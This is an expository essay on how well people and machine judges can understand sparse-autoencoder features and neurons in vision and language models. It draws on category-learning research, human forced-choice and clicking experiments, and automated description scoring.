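A plain SAE feature is a weighted sum with a cut-off, so the inputs that activate it are linearly separable from other inputs in the network's activation space. The same inputs need not be linearly separable in the attributes people see, and even where they are, the experiments give no reason to expect that separability alone will help people learn the feature.

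### Features that respond to either of two things

A polysemantic feature that responds to cat faces and car fronts is an either-or category, and the experiments suggest that people will struggle to learn it as one category. In Type II, black squares and white triangles are hard to group partly because the white squares and black triangles outside the group each share an attribute with both kinds of member. But very few pictures are halfway between a cat and a car. Someone could learn "cats" and "car fronts" as two familiar categories and remember that the feature responds to both.

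That strategy requires noticing that there are two clusters, which depends partly on what the learner expects. Flannagan and colleagues (1986) taught people two categories in succession, the second of which had several separate clusters. People learned the second category more easily if the first also had several clusters, or was lopsided, than if its members were bunched around an average. An interpreter who has just read twenty features with one meaning each may similarly be slow to recognise a feature with two. Warning interpreters that some features have several meanings might help, as might starting with an obvious example of such a feature.

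The features hardest to learn from examples should be those that depend on a combination of attributes that predict little separately. Suppose a text feature responds to formal praise and to complaints in slang, but not to formal complaints or to praise in slang. This is a Type II grouping, because neither tone nor formality alone would predict the response. An interpreter would have to guess that these two attributes matter, out of all the ways texts differ, whereas Shepard and colleagues' participants had only three attributes to consider.

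### Learning with background knowledge

Medin (2010), in *Comments on models and categorization theories*, describes the limits of this kind of research around 1980, when most experiments spent under an hour teaching students two categories of figures that meant little to them. He judged that the figures and participants had barely changed thirty years later, and warned that findings about students often do not apply to other people. Interpreters read meaningful text and pictures and may know a lot about the subject matter, so results from the eight figures may exaggerate how much logical form matters.

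Michael Pazzani showed in 1991 that prior knowledge can reverse which of two categories is easier to learn. His participants saw pictures of an adult or a child either stretching a balloon or dipping it in water. The balloon was small or large, and yellow or purple. When participants had to learn which pictures were "alphas", a category that required a small yellow balloon was easier than one that required either an adult or a stretched balloon. Other participants had to learn which balloons would inflate. They found "adult or stretched" easier, because they already knew that adults have stronger lungs and that stretching a balloon makes it easier to blow up.

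Gregory Murphy and Paul Allopenna (1994) found a similar benefit for categories with many attributes. Their participants learned a category faster when its attributes fitted a theme than when they were unrelated. For example, being heavily insulated and driving on glaciers fit together as attributes of a vehicle for cold places. With a theme in mind, people do not need to memorise each attribute separately, and they can guess attributes they have not yet seen.

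These results suggest that an either-or feature is easier to interpret when the interpreter knows how its parts are connected. Bricken and colleagues' feature for DNA sequences also responds to a prefix that comes before them. Logically this is an "or", but a biologist would see both parts as one topic. However, the experiments used categories that agreed with what people knew, and nothing in SAE training ensures that features will do the same.

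### Generalising from a few examples

All these learners saw non-members as well as members. People can also learn a category from members alone, and often from very few. In *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) explain how, building on a theory of generalisation that Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths set out in 2001. Suppose someone who speaks another language points at a Dalmatian and calls it a "fep". The word might mean Dalmatian, dog or animal. If they then call three more Dalmatians feps, all three meanings are still possible, but "Dalmatian" seems much more likely, because if "fep" meant any dog, it would be a suspicious coincidence that every example was a Dalmatian.

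The theory turns this intuition into a formula. For a possible meaning h that includes all n examples,

belief in h ∝ prior(h) ÷ size(h)ⁿ

The prior is how plausible the meaning was before any examples, and the size is the number of things it covers. A meaning that leaves out any of the examples gets zero. The formula follows from assuming that each example is a random draw from the category. If a category has K members, the chance of drawing any particular one is 1/K, and the chance of a particular series of n draws is 1/Kⁿ. Each example that fits both a smaller and a larger category therefore shifts the odds toward the smaller one, which Xu and Tenenbaum call the size principle.

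Suppose "Dalmatian", "dog" and "animal" have relative sizes of 1, 4 and 40, and priors of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. "Dog" has the highest prior because people usually expect a new word to name a basic-level category. After one Dalmatian, the scores are 0.1 ÷ 1 = 0.1, 0.8 ÷ 4 = 0.2 and 0.1 ÷ 40 = 0.0025. They total 0.3025, so the belief in "dog" is 0.2 ÷ 0.3025, or 66%. After three Dalmatians, the score for "dog" falls to 0.8 ÷ 4³ = 0.0125, while the score for "Dalmatian" is still 0.1.

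| Possible meaning | Before any example | After one Dalmatian | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalmatian | 10% | 33% | 67% | 89% |
| Dog | 80% | 66% | 33% | 11% |
| Animal | 10% | 0.8% | 0.04% | 0.001% |

To decide whether a Labrador is a fep, the person adds up the probabilities they assign to all the meanings of "fep" that include Labradors. The total is 67% after seeing one Dalmatian as an example and 11% after seeing three.

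Xu and Tenenbaum tested the theory on 22 students, who helped a puppet to find "feps" and other things among photographs of 24 objects. When students had seen one example, such as a Dalmatian, they chose 76% of the other items from the same basic category, such as a Labrador. When they had seen three examples from the same narrow category, they chose only 16%. Three different dogs had the opposite effect, raising the figure to 91%. (The invented case comes close to the first two percentages, but that is luck, since nobody fitted its sizes and priors to the data.)

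A category's prior plausibility matters as much as its size. If someone treated every possible set of objects as equally plausible, they would always choose the smallest set containing the examples and conclude that "fep" applied only to those examples. People generalise only because they consider relatively few categories plausible meanings. An interpreter likewise cannot infer a category they would never think of, however many examples they see.

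This qualifies the expectation that laypeople will label a sparrow feature "birds", though those who cannot tell sparrows from other small birds still will. If the category "sparrow" is a quarter of the size of "bird", seeing twenty sparrows multiplies the odds in favour of "sparrow" by 4²⁰, or about a trillion. Even someone who first gave "sparrow" a one-in-a-million chance should end up almost certain of it. People don't weigh evidence this exactly, but the arithmetic suggests that a page of near-identical examples can overcome the preference for the basic level in anyone who can recognise what the examples share.

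### Doubts about the suspicious coincidence

Later experiments had conflicting results on how general the narrowing effect is. John Spencer and colleagues (2011) predicted that it would depend on seeing the three examples together, which makes their similarity obvious. According to *Learning Words in Space and Time*, showing the examples one after another removed or reversed the effect in several experiments. This would matter to interpreters, who usually see a feature's top examples all on one page.

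But Goldberg, Emberson and Treves (2015) found the effect in 511 online participants whether the three examples appeared together or in sequence, and whether they were distinct or identical. The result for identical examples is hard for the theory to explain if people take identical pictures to be the same object, because seeing one object three times should count as one draw. Xu and Tenenbaum had reported that children narrowed a word's meaning after seeing three similar objects but not after hearing a single object named three times.

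In *Still Suspicious*, Lewis and Frank (2018) varied the procedure across 12 experiments and concluded that the order of the trials mattered rather than the timing of the examples. Xu and Tenenbaum's students always did the trials with one example before those with three. A student who had just picked out all the dogs after seeing one Dalmatian might wonder why the puppet was now showing three, and look for a different answer. Some of the narrowing may therefore come from reasoning about what the experimenter wants. People do seem to choose more narrowly after three similar examples than after one, but how much more narrowly depends on the procedure.

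### How the examples were chosen

The size principle depends on the assumption that examples are drawn at random. In another experiment, Xu and Tenenbaum tested whether people recognise this. For one group of learners, the experimenter pointed to three very similar objects and called each one a fep. For the other group, she named only the first object and asked the learner to find two more, offering children a sticker if they got both right. These learners played safe and chose objects much like the first, and the experimenter confirmed their choices, so both groups saw practically the same three examples. Yet adults and preschool children interpreted the word more narrowly when the experimenter had chosen the examples than when they had chosen for themselves.

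This response is right because a learner who picks two more Dalmatians to be safe would do so whether "fep" meant Dalmatian or dog, so the choice isn't evidence for the narrower meaning. Each meaning that includes the examples keeps its prior probability, and in the invented case the belief in "dog" stays at 80% no matter how many Dalmatians the learner picks.

A feature's strongest-activating examples are not a random sample of its category either, because the search program selects the most extreme ones. If a feature responds to all dogs but most strongly to Dalmatians, its top examples will all be Dalmatians, just as they would be for a feature that responds only to Dalmatians. An interpreter who treats them as a random sample will think it a suspicious coincidence that they are all Dalmatians, when the selection caused this, and will describe the feature too narrowly. O'Mahony and colleagues'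 top images for "square" were all large, which could mislead someone in the same way.

The invented case shows how large the error can be. Suppose "dog" consists of four equally common breeds. Half of all dog features respond most strongly to a single breed, which is equally likely to be any of the four, and the other half have a mixture of breeds among their top examples. The top three examples will then all be Dalmatians one time in eight for a dog feature and every time for a Dalmatian feature. With the same priors as before, the scores are 0.8 × ⅛ = 0.1 for "dog" and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for "Dalmatian", so the two are equally likely. Someone who assumed the examples were drawn at random would be 89% sure of "Dalmatian".

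If one breed fills the whole top of the range, adding more top examples does not help. Twenty Dalmatians look far more convincing than three, but they are no better evidence. The same reasoning helps to explain the BERT illusion, in which ten top sentences from one dataset shared a theme that the top sentences from another did not.

People account for how examples are chosen when they can see it happening, so interpreters might do the same if they understood the search. To test this, a researcher could show two groups the same page of examples, telling one group that these are the strongest activations and the other that they are a random sample of everything that activates the feature. If the first group does not predict a wider range of responses than the second, knowing about the selection is not enough, and the examples themselves have to change.

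### Adding a contrasting example

One well-chosen contrast can narrow down a grouping more than many similar examples can. Xu and Tenenbaum point out that if one Dalmatian is a fep and one Labrador is not, "fep" cannot mean "dog" or "animal". In the invented case, this contrast raises the belief in "Dalmatian" from 33% to 100%, while two more Dalmatians would raise it only to 89%. The conclusion also no longer depends on how the examples were chosen. For a network feature, the equivalent is an input that resembles the top examples but does not activate the feature.

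An active example can correct the opposite mistake. If three Dalmatians are at the top of a feature's range and a Labrador activates it more weakly, the feature cannot be for Dalmatians alone and is almost certainly for dogs in general.

Contrasts work this well only when the right category is among those the person is considering. Suppose the weaker example is the front of a car. None of the three meanings covers both Dalmatians and cars except by accident, so the person has to think of an either-or category or dismiss the car as a mistake. People sometimes dismiss an odd example as an outlier, which would be easy with one car among nineteen dogs. Several cars would be harder to ignore, so a page meant to reveal a polysemantic feature should include more than one example from each cluster.

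## Experiments in which people predict or describe what a feature responds to

In most experiments on how well people understand real network features, participants see contrasting examples as well as examples that strongly activate the feature. In the first experiments, people were correct about nine times out of ten when predicting which of two new images would activate a neuron. However, a control experiment in 2026 showed that people do better than chance at this task even with almost no information about what activates the neuron. The researchers replaced the task with two others, in which people point to where a feature responds or describe it in words. All of these experiments used image networks.

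### Choosing between two images

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, introduced a forced-choice task that later studies adapted. One side of the screen shows nine images that strongly activate a neuron, and the other shows nine that activate it least. Between them are two new images, one from each end of the neuron's activation range. The participant picks the one that they think strongly activates the neuron, and guessing is right half the time.

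The neurons came from Inception V1, an image classifier. A neuron in this kind of network computes the same quantity at every position in an image, so the researchers averaged its activation over all positions.

In the first experiment, ten people who already knew about such networks judged 45 neurons. They chose correctly 92% of the time when the reference images were photographs, and 82% of the time when they were synthetic images made to activate the neuron as strongly as possible. Without reference images they performed close to chance, so the two new images alone were not enough to identify the answer.

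A second experiment, with 23 participants, varied the number of reference images. Participants were right 73% of the time after seeing one strongly activating photograph, and 91% after seeing nine from each end of the range. The ten experts did no better than the 13 laypeople. This is compatible with the view that background knowledge helps people grasp categories, since knowing how networks work does not help anyone recognise a bird or a style of building.

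Borowski and colleagues noticed that people did best with neurons whose images showed clear object parts or shapes. The hard neurons had varied images, responded to something that matches no human concept, or had images that were similar in several ways, so it was unclear which similarity mattered. Participants' correct answers often surprised the researchers, who did not know how people had found them. Three participants said that the least-activating images were important to their decisions.

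### Less extreme images

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran the task on 767 neurons from nine networks and collected 76,000 responses that passed their quality checks. With photographs as reference images, people scored about 80% on every network. They scored slightly lower on the newest designs than on Inception V1, which was almost ten years old. They did not score higher on networks that classified images more accurately or made decisions more like a person's.

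These scores come from the easiest version of the task, in which the two new images are among the most extreme in the dataset. For two networks, the researchers repeated the task with less extreme images. In the mildest change, the activating image came from the 99th percentile of the neuron's activations. ImageNet, the set of labelled photographs they used, has about 1.28 million training images, so about 12,800 would activate the neuron more strongly. Even with this change, scores fell sharply when the reference images were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthetic. Neurons that were easy in the original version were not reliably easy in the harder versions.

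The less extreme images may have activated the neuron for a different reason, in which case the reference images would not have helped participants judge them. Zimmermann and colleagues think this unlikely, because the activations of the neurons they checked formed a single smooth distribution with no separate peak at the top. But two unrelated kinds of image can activate a neuron equally strongly, and their activations would then also form a single smooth distribution. Either way, a participant who scores 80% can tell images at the top of a neuron's activation range from images at the bottom, but may know little about images just below the top.

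The task also doesn't require people to work out what the activating images have in common. In the exemplar model, they would compare the new images with the ones on either side and choose by similarity. Someone could score perfectly on a neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts, as long as the nine reference images included both.

Other studies, including *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) and *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), have used people's judgments mainly to check automatic scores.

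### Neurons and learned directions

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, used the forced-choice task to test whether learned directions in activation space are easier for people to understand than neurons. For each of 80 neurons from the classifier ResNet50, they found the 300 images that activated it most strongly. They then used non-negative matrix factorisation to split the whole layer's activations on those images into ten directions. Like a sparse autoencoder, this method rewrites activations as a combination of learned directions, but it allows no negative numbers. From each set of ten, they tested the direction that most often had the highest activation on the 300 images.

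They ran three experiments, which 392 participants completed successfully. The table shows how often people chose correctly.

| Network | Contrasting images | Neurons | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Least activating | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50 | Matched by subject | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | Matched by subject | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Learned directions were easier each time, by 4 to 9 percentage points. This advantage looks small compared with the one Bricken and colleagues reported for a language model, but their single scorer had the harder task of judging how well he or she could explain each feature, rather than choosing between two extreme images.

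The second and third experiments tried to prevent people from choosing correctly by an image's subject alone. If a neuron responds to fish scales, its top images will show fish and its least-activating images may show dogs, so people can pick the fish without noticing the scales. The researchers therefore searched the 400 images that activated each neuron least for contrasting images with the same subject as the activating ones, or a related subject.

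Participants' scores on ResNet50 barely changed, perhaps because few of them had relied on the shortcut or because the matching had not removed it. After looking through the trials, the researchers judged that the matching had only partly worked.

### Choosing by elimination

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues measured the shortcut directly. In their example, the least-activating images show corn. If one of the two new images also shows corn, a participant can reject it and choose the other, knowing only that the neuron doesn't detect corn.

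For the control, they replaced the nine strongly activating images with images from the middle of the neuron's range, ranked around 25,000th out of 50,000. These images give almost no clue to what activates the neuron, so people who relied on understanding it should have scored 50%. Instead, 62 participants scored 60.0% over 2,480 trials on ResNet-50, and 46 participants scored 53.6% over 1,840 trials on ViT-B/32, a newer type of network called a vision transformer. Both scores are significantly above chance. Since Borowski and colleagues' participants were close to chance with no reference images at all, the extra correct answers probably came from the least-activating images.

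If people always answer correctly when elimination is possible and guess otherwise, then elimination was possible in 20% of the ResNet-50 trials. Guessing correctly on half of the other 80% would bring total accuracy to 60%. The same calculation gives 7% of trials for ViT-B/32.

The shortcut helps participants more with one network than the other, so the networks' raw scores are not comparable. Zimmermann and colleagues' participants had scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on ViT-B/32. Colin and colleagues subtract each network's control score, which puts ViT-B/32 ahead.

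| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Score in the original task | 83% | 80% |
| Score in the control | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference | 23.0 points | 26.4 points |
| Difference as a share of the possible gain | 57.5% | 56.9% |

The reversal depends on the method of correction. Understanding a feature cannot improve an answer that elimination already makes correct, so it could add at most 40 points to the control score for ResNet-50 and 46.4 points for ViT-B/32. The last row divides each difference by this maximum, and the two networks are almost equal. The control therefore shows that ResNet-50's three-point lead is little evidence that it is easier to understand, but it does not show that ViT-B/32 is easier. Zimmermann and colleagues also gave little weight to such leads, since they treated ten points as a difference of practical importance.

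Images that activate a neuron least mostly rule out descriptions that nobody would have considered. When these images share a subject of their own, people can also easily answer without understanding what the neuron responds to. The evidence therefore doesn't count against using contrasting examples that closely resemble the active ones.

### Clicking and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks that people cannot solve by eliminating options. In one, people click where they think a feature responds in a new image. The researchers call success at this task localizability. In the other, people describe the feature in a short sentence, which measures what the researchers call semanticity.

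The researchers compared six vision transformers. ViT-S and ViT-B are supervised models, which learned to predict category labels that people had assigned to images. The other four are foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned to match images with text. ViT-S is smaller than the other five.

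For each model, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of a late layer. To choose features, they took one image from each of 559 broad classes that underlie ImageNet's 1,000 labels. They trained a simple classifier on top of each model and selected the three features that mattered most to its prediction for each image. This gave 1,677 trials per model and about 5,900 different features in total. In a pilot study, they had found that judging many features a few times gave a steadier average for a model than judging a few features many times, but the scores provide little information about any individual feature.

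In both tasks, people first studied nine images that strongly activated the feature, heatmaps showing where it responded in them, and a synthetic image. The instructions warned that the feature might not respond to the main object in the picture.

The score for a click depends on the heatmap of the new image, which participants did not see. Write p for the proportion of the heatmap's pixels with values no higher than the clicked pixel's, and m for the proportion with values no higher than the heatmap's average. Then

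score = 0.5 × p ÷ m, if p is less than m

score = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) ÷ (1 − m), otherwise

Suppose a feature responds to a dog's ears, and 80% of the pixels in a picture of a dog are below the heatmap's average, so m is 0.8. Someone clicks near the edge of an ear, where the value is higher than at 90% of the pixels, so p is 0.9. The score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 ÷ 0.2, or 0.75. If they had clicked on the dog's back, where p is 0.6, the score would have been 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 0.375.

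Colin and colleagues define chance as 0.5, the score for clicking on a pixel of average value. But someone who clicked at random would average 0.75 − 0.5m, where m is the fraction of pixels below average, which is 0.5 only if m is 0.5. In the example with the dog's ears, random clicks would average 0.35. People might also score well by always clicking on the main object, because features that matter for classifying a picture are likely to respond somewhere on it. A control with uninformative examples, like the one for the forced-choice task, would show how well people score with this strategy.

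The researchers scored descriptions in two ways. Plausibility measures how well a description fits small crops from the nine strongly activating images, as scored by a model that compares text with pictures. The researchers took the crops from where the feature responds most, so that precise descriptions would get credit. For one feature, "stingray's bulging eyes" and "stingray" scored the same on whole images, but the longer description scored higher on the crops. Agreement measures how similar people's descriptions of the same feature are. Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

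### Scores for the six models

The results come from 377 participants who passed the quality checks, 228 of whom did the clicking task. The table shows median scores for clicks and descriptions, and average confidence.

| Model | Clicks (%) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (supervised) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
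| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored lower than ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size, on clicks and on both measures of descriptions. A description of an unrelated feature would score about 0.19 for plausibility on average. SigLIP's margin above that baseline is about a quarter smaller than ViT-B's, though the models' raw plausibility scores differ only slightly.

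DINOv2's features got the highest confidence ratings but the lowest scores for clicks and agreement, and the second-lowest for plausibility. The average confidence ratings for all the models are within 0.3 points of one another, so people were not much surer about DINOv2 than about the rest. Still, ranking the models by confidence alone would have put one of the least interpretable first.

The gap in click scores is more reliable for some models than for others. When the researchers computed the heatmaps by a different method and rescored the same clicks, ViT-B still came first with 73.8%, and DINOv2 and SigLIP were still well behind. But DINOv3 and CLIP came within two points of ViT-B and scored higher than ViT-S. The descriptions are therefore stronger evidence than the clicks that DINOv3's and CLIP's features are harder to understand than ViT-B's.

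Models with higher click scores also tended to have better descriptions, with correlations of 0.84 for plausibility and 0.82 for agreement. Colin and colleagues conclude that either task alone may be enough in future. That might be true for ranking models, but the researchers also show individual features that people could locate but described badly, as the exemplar view predicts, and others that people described well but could not locate. Finding out how common such cases are would require comparing individual features rather than averages over whole models.

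### Properties that go with higher scores

Colin and colleagues then looked for properties of the models that might explain the differences. The table shows how several of these properties correlate with the three measures of understanding.

| Property of the model | Clicks | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locality of its features' responses | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Match with coarse similarity judgments (THINGS) | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
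| Match with coarse similarity judgments (Levels) | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match with fine similarity judgments (Levels) | 0.20 | 0.26 | −0.06 |
| Match with fine similarity judgments (NIGHTS) | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.33 |
| Accuracy at classifying ImageNet images | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Accuracy at dividing scenes into labelled regions | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |

With only six models, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.81 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so only the first two rows qualify. Six models are also too few to support the researchers' inference from the last two rows that interpretability and capability are unrelated. A correlation of −0.77 would suggest a serious trade-off if it held for a larger set of models.

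### Locality

Locality is the degree to which a feature's response is confined to a small part of an image. Colin and colleagues measured it on each feature's heatmaps with a formula that gives 0 if the response is equal everywhere and 1 if it is all in one pixel. For a heatmap with n pixels,

locality = (√n − L₁ ÷ L₂) ÷ (√n − 1)

Here L₁ is the sum of the pixel values and L₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. If k pixels have the same positive value and the rest are zero, L₁ ÷ L₂ is √k. In a 100-pixel heatmap, a response confined to 4 pixels has a locality of (10 − 2) ÷ 9, or 0.89, and a response spread over 25 has a locality of 0.56.

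A concentrated response should help people because they can see which part of each picture to compare. If the heatmaps for nine pictures of dogs show that a feature responds only to the ears, people can rule out fur, grass and collars, any of which might matter if the feature responded to most of each picture. By the reasoning in research on category learning, a concentrated response reduces the number of attributes a learner has to consider.

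The scoring method probably doesn't explain the correlation. The more concentrated a response is, the more pixels tend to be below the heatmap's average, which lowers the score for a random click. A click at any given percentile also scores less as m rises, so the formula is stricter on local features. The crops don't explain the result for descriptions either, since the supervised models also scored higher on plausibility when the researchers used whole images.

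Zimmermann and colleagues had already tested a similar idea and found little support for it. They measured the local contrast in each neuron's responses, expecting people to score higher on the forced-choice task for neurons with a clear peak at one location. Within individual networks, the rank correlation between this contrast and the forced-choice score ranged from −0.24 to 0.14.

The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Zimmermann and colleagues asked people to choose between two whole images without heatmaps, which does not require knowing where a neuron responds. Colin and colleagues compared averages for whole models, and a pattern across models need not hold among the features within one. Training could make a model's features both more local and more readable on average, even if its most local features were no more readable than the others. Correlating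 locality with click scores among the hundreds of features in each model would test whether the more local features are also more readable.

Results from DINOv3 give some evidence that locality itself matters. Unlike the training of most foundation models, DINOv3's explicitly encourages local features, and people clicked much more accurately on its features than on DINOv2's. But the two models also differ in other ways, so a stronger test would compare two copies of one model that differ only in whether training rewards local responses.

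### Coarse and fine similarity

Researchers often measure how people see similarity by showing them three images and asking which is the odd one out. For a model, the odd one out is the image that produces internal activations least like those of the other two. The model's match with people is the proportion of cases in which its odd one out is the image people chose.

An odd-one-out task measures different things depending on its images. The THINGS collection covers 1,854 kinds of object, according to *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*. These are basic-level categories such as "dog" and "car", which belong to 27 broader ones such as "animal" and "vehicle", according to *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*. Choosing the odd one out of a buffalo, a spider and some grass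 therefore draws on a person's sense of how basic categories relate to one another. Colin and colleagues call this coarse similarity.

Fine similarity concerns differences within a category, such as those between two butterflies. *DiffSim* (2024) describes the NIGHTS collection, which tests fine similarity with 20,019 sets of three images, each containing an original and two altered versions. People judge which version is closer to the original. A third collection, Levels, has fine sets with all three images from one ImageNet category and coarse sets with images from three different categories, according to *Learning Human-Aligned Representations with Contrastive Learning and Generative Similarity* (2024).

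Models that matched people more closely on coarse similarity tended to have features that people could locate and describe, but a closer match on fine similarity did not predict this. This may be partly because the six models hardly differ on the fine judgments, so those judgments have little chance of predicting which models have interpretable features. In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) report that the models' match with people ranges only from 83.5% to 87.8% on NIGHTS, which tests fine similarity. The range is 40.8% to 50.7% on THINGS, which tests coarse similarity and where chance is 33%.

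The correlation with coarse similarity is also less certain than it looks. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* reports 0.84 as a rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models. But in the published scores, 0.84 is the ordinary correlation, which also uses the size of the differences between models. The rank correlation is about 0.77, which is not significant. A standard approximation puts the 95% confidence interval for the ordinary correlation at 0.09 to 0.98. The interval for fine similarity on NIGHTS is −0.92 to 0.60, which overlaps it.

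Colin and colleagues also tested many properties. Counting those in the appendices, they report 33 correlations between 11 properties and three measures of understanding. If the significance threshold were corrected for 33 tests, only the correlation between locality and plausibility would clearly pass. That correction is harsh because the three measures are closely related, but it shows that some of the other results could easily be due to chance.

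A comparison of only six models can also show strong correlations that nobody was looking for. The better a sparse autoencoder reproduced a model's activations, the lower that model's click score was, with a correlation of −0.76 on the published figures. This might reflect a real difference in how the models represent images, or it might be a coincidence.

### Do broad categories make features easier to grasp?

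Colin and colleagues suggest that people can understand a feature more easily if it groups things they consider broadly similar. This would fit the evidence that people learn categories more easily when what they already know connects the members.

However, their measure of similarity describes a model's activations as a whole, not the groupings that individual features make. A model could separate animals from vehicles overall and still have a feature that responds to both headlights and eyes. Another model might arrange broad categories in ways that people find strange but still have a clear feature for zebra stripes.

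Individual models' scores give the suggestion only mixed support. CLIP and DINOv3 have almost identical click scores, although CLIP matches people on THINGS in 50.7% of cases and DINOv3 in 43.3%, a difference equal to three-quarters of the range among the six models. ViT-B matches people about as often as CLIP, but its click score is six points higher. Much of the correlation comes from DINOv2 and SigLIP, which score lowest on both measures.

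People grasp basic categories such as "chair" more easily than broader ones such as "furniture", which is another reason to doubt that interpretability depends on broad categories. A feature for chairs should be easy to understand whether the model places chairs near tables or near ladders. Matching people's coarse judgments might still indicate something useful, such as a tendency to respond to kinds of object rather than to incidental lighting or background.

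Researchers could test the suggestion on individual features within a single model. For each feature, they could sample images from across its activation range and ask one group of people how similar the objects in them are, while another group does the clicking task. If the suggestion is right, the second group should do the task more accurately for features whose objects the first group considered more alike. This test would have hundreds of cases instead of the present six, and the training would be the same for all of them.

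### Human labels and ImageNet

Both supervised models learned from labels that people had assigned, which could explain their lead even if locality and similarity played no part. Training a model to separate dogs from cars favors features that match those categories, which people can already name. The labels would then raise the model's scores for clicks, descriptions and coarse similarity, and the three would be correlated even if none affected the others.

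Among the four foundation models alone, the correlation between coarse similarity and click scores is still 0.73. Four models are far too few to rule anything out, but the result suggests that the supervised models do not fully account for the correlation. Human input in training is clearly not enough to make features easy to understand, because CLIP and SigLIP both learned from text paired with images, and SigLIP's features were among the hardest to understand.

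The choice of features may also have favoured the supervised models. Colin and colleagues trained every sparse autoencoder on ImageNet images and selected the features that mattered most for predicting ImageNet classes. This helped them find comparable features in six different models. But a foundation model serves many other purposes, and its features for those purposes might be easier or harder to understand. Testing randomly drawn features on images from outside ImageNet would show whether the gap remains.

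Colin and colleagues offer another possible explanation, which is that foundation models perform so well partly because they have "superhuman" features that are useful but hard for people to make sense of. Their experiment doesn't test this, because participants saw nine examples of each feature and didn't get long training with corrections. Such training can teach people even categories that have no simple rule, so people might also be able to learn features they can't locate after nine examples.

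### Plausible descriptions that are wrong

A description can fit a feature's strongest examples and still be wrong about what the feature responds to. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that the images that most strongly activate a neuron that responds to feathers would probably show birds. A participant who wrote "birds" would get a good plausibility score, since the word fits those images very well. Other participants would probably write "birds" too, because people prefer basic-level names, and their agreement would make the description look even better.

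The plausibility score cannot catch this error because it compares the description only with images that strongly activate the feature. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that the score does not directly test whether a description is right, and say there is no reliable way to do so with the vision models they studied.

Researchers could test each description by giving it to someone who has not seen the examples and asking which new images will activate the feature. For the feather feature, the images might include a feather boa and a plucked chicken. Someone who had read "feathers" would choose the boa, while someone who had read "birds" would choose the chicken. The person who wrote the description could answer the same questions, which would show whether they had understood more than they wrote down.

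## Machine judges of feature descriptions and how well they stand in for people

A good way to test a description is to give it to someone who has not seen the examples, but nobody could recruit enough people to test every feature of a large SAE. Researchers therefore usually give the description to a machine judge, which predicts when the feature will be active, and score the description by how well these predictions match the real activations. The score is evidence about human understanding only if people would make similar predictions.

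### How a model scores a description

The procedure dates from May 2023, when Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, applied it to GPT-2, an early language model. GPT-4 read passages that strongly activate a neuron, with the activation on each token, and wrote a short description. A model then read the description and some other text, and predicted the neuron's activation on each token from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the predictions p and the real activations a:

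score = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) ÷ √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²]

Here Σ sums over all the tokens, and ā and p̄ are the average activation and the average prediction. Suppose the neuron's activations on "the cold river bank" are 0, 0, 8 and 4. Given the description "bodies of water", a judge might predict 0, 0, 10 and 0. The score is then 50 ÷ √(44 × 75), or 0.87. Halving every prediction would not change the score, because correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the predictions.

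In its summary of the project, OpenAI reported that most of the descriptions of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, and most of those neurons were not very interesting. GPT-4 also wrote worse descriptions than people did. Bau Lab's teaching page *Automated Interpretability* reports that larger models made better predictions from a description but still did worse than people. These comparisons used GPT-4 as it was in 2023, so they are weak evidence about current models.

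Predicting a number for every token takes a lot of computation, so later researchers looked for simpler tasks. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents an open-source version of the procedure for SAE features, with five new ways to score descriptions. In one, called detection, the judge decides which passages activate the feature. In another, called fuzzing, the judge sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, uses detection with 14 passages per feature: two that activate it most strongly, two sampled in proportion to their activation, and ten random ones.

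Some current versions use a wider range of inputs. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) had a Gemini model describe each feature from ten documents sampled across its activation range. The model then used only the description to sort 50 documents into bands from inactive to most active. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used an agent that wrote its own test inputs, including some that should activate the feature if the description was right and near misses that should not. The agent checked which inputs activated the feature and revised the description for up to ten rounds.

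Near misses can expose a description that is too narrow, but only if the agent includes cases that the description omits. If a feature responds to cat faces and car fronts and the description is "cat faces", the near misses will probably be dogs and foxes. None will activate the feature, so the description will get a perfect score.

### The pet neuron

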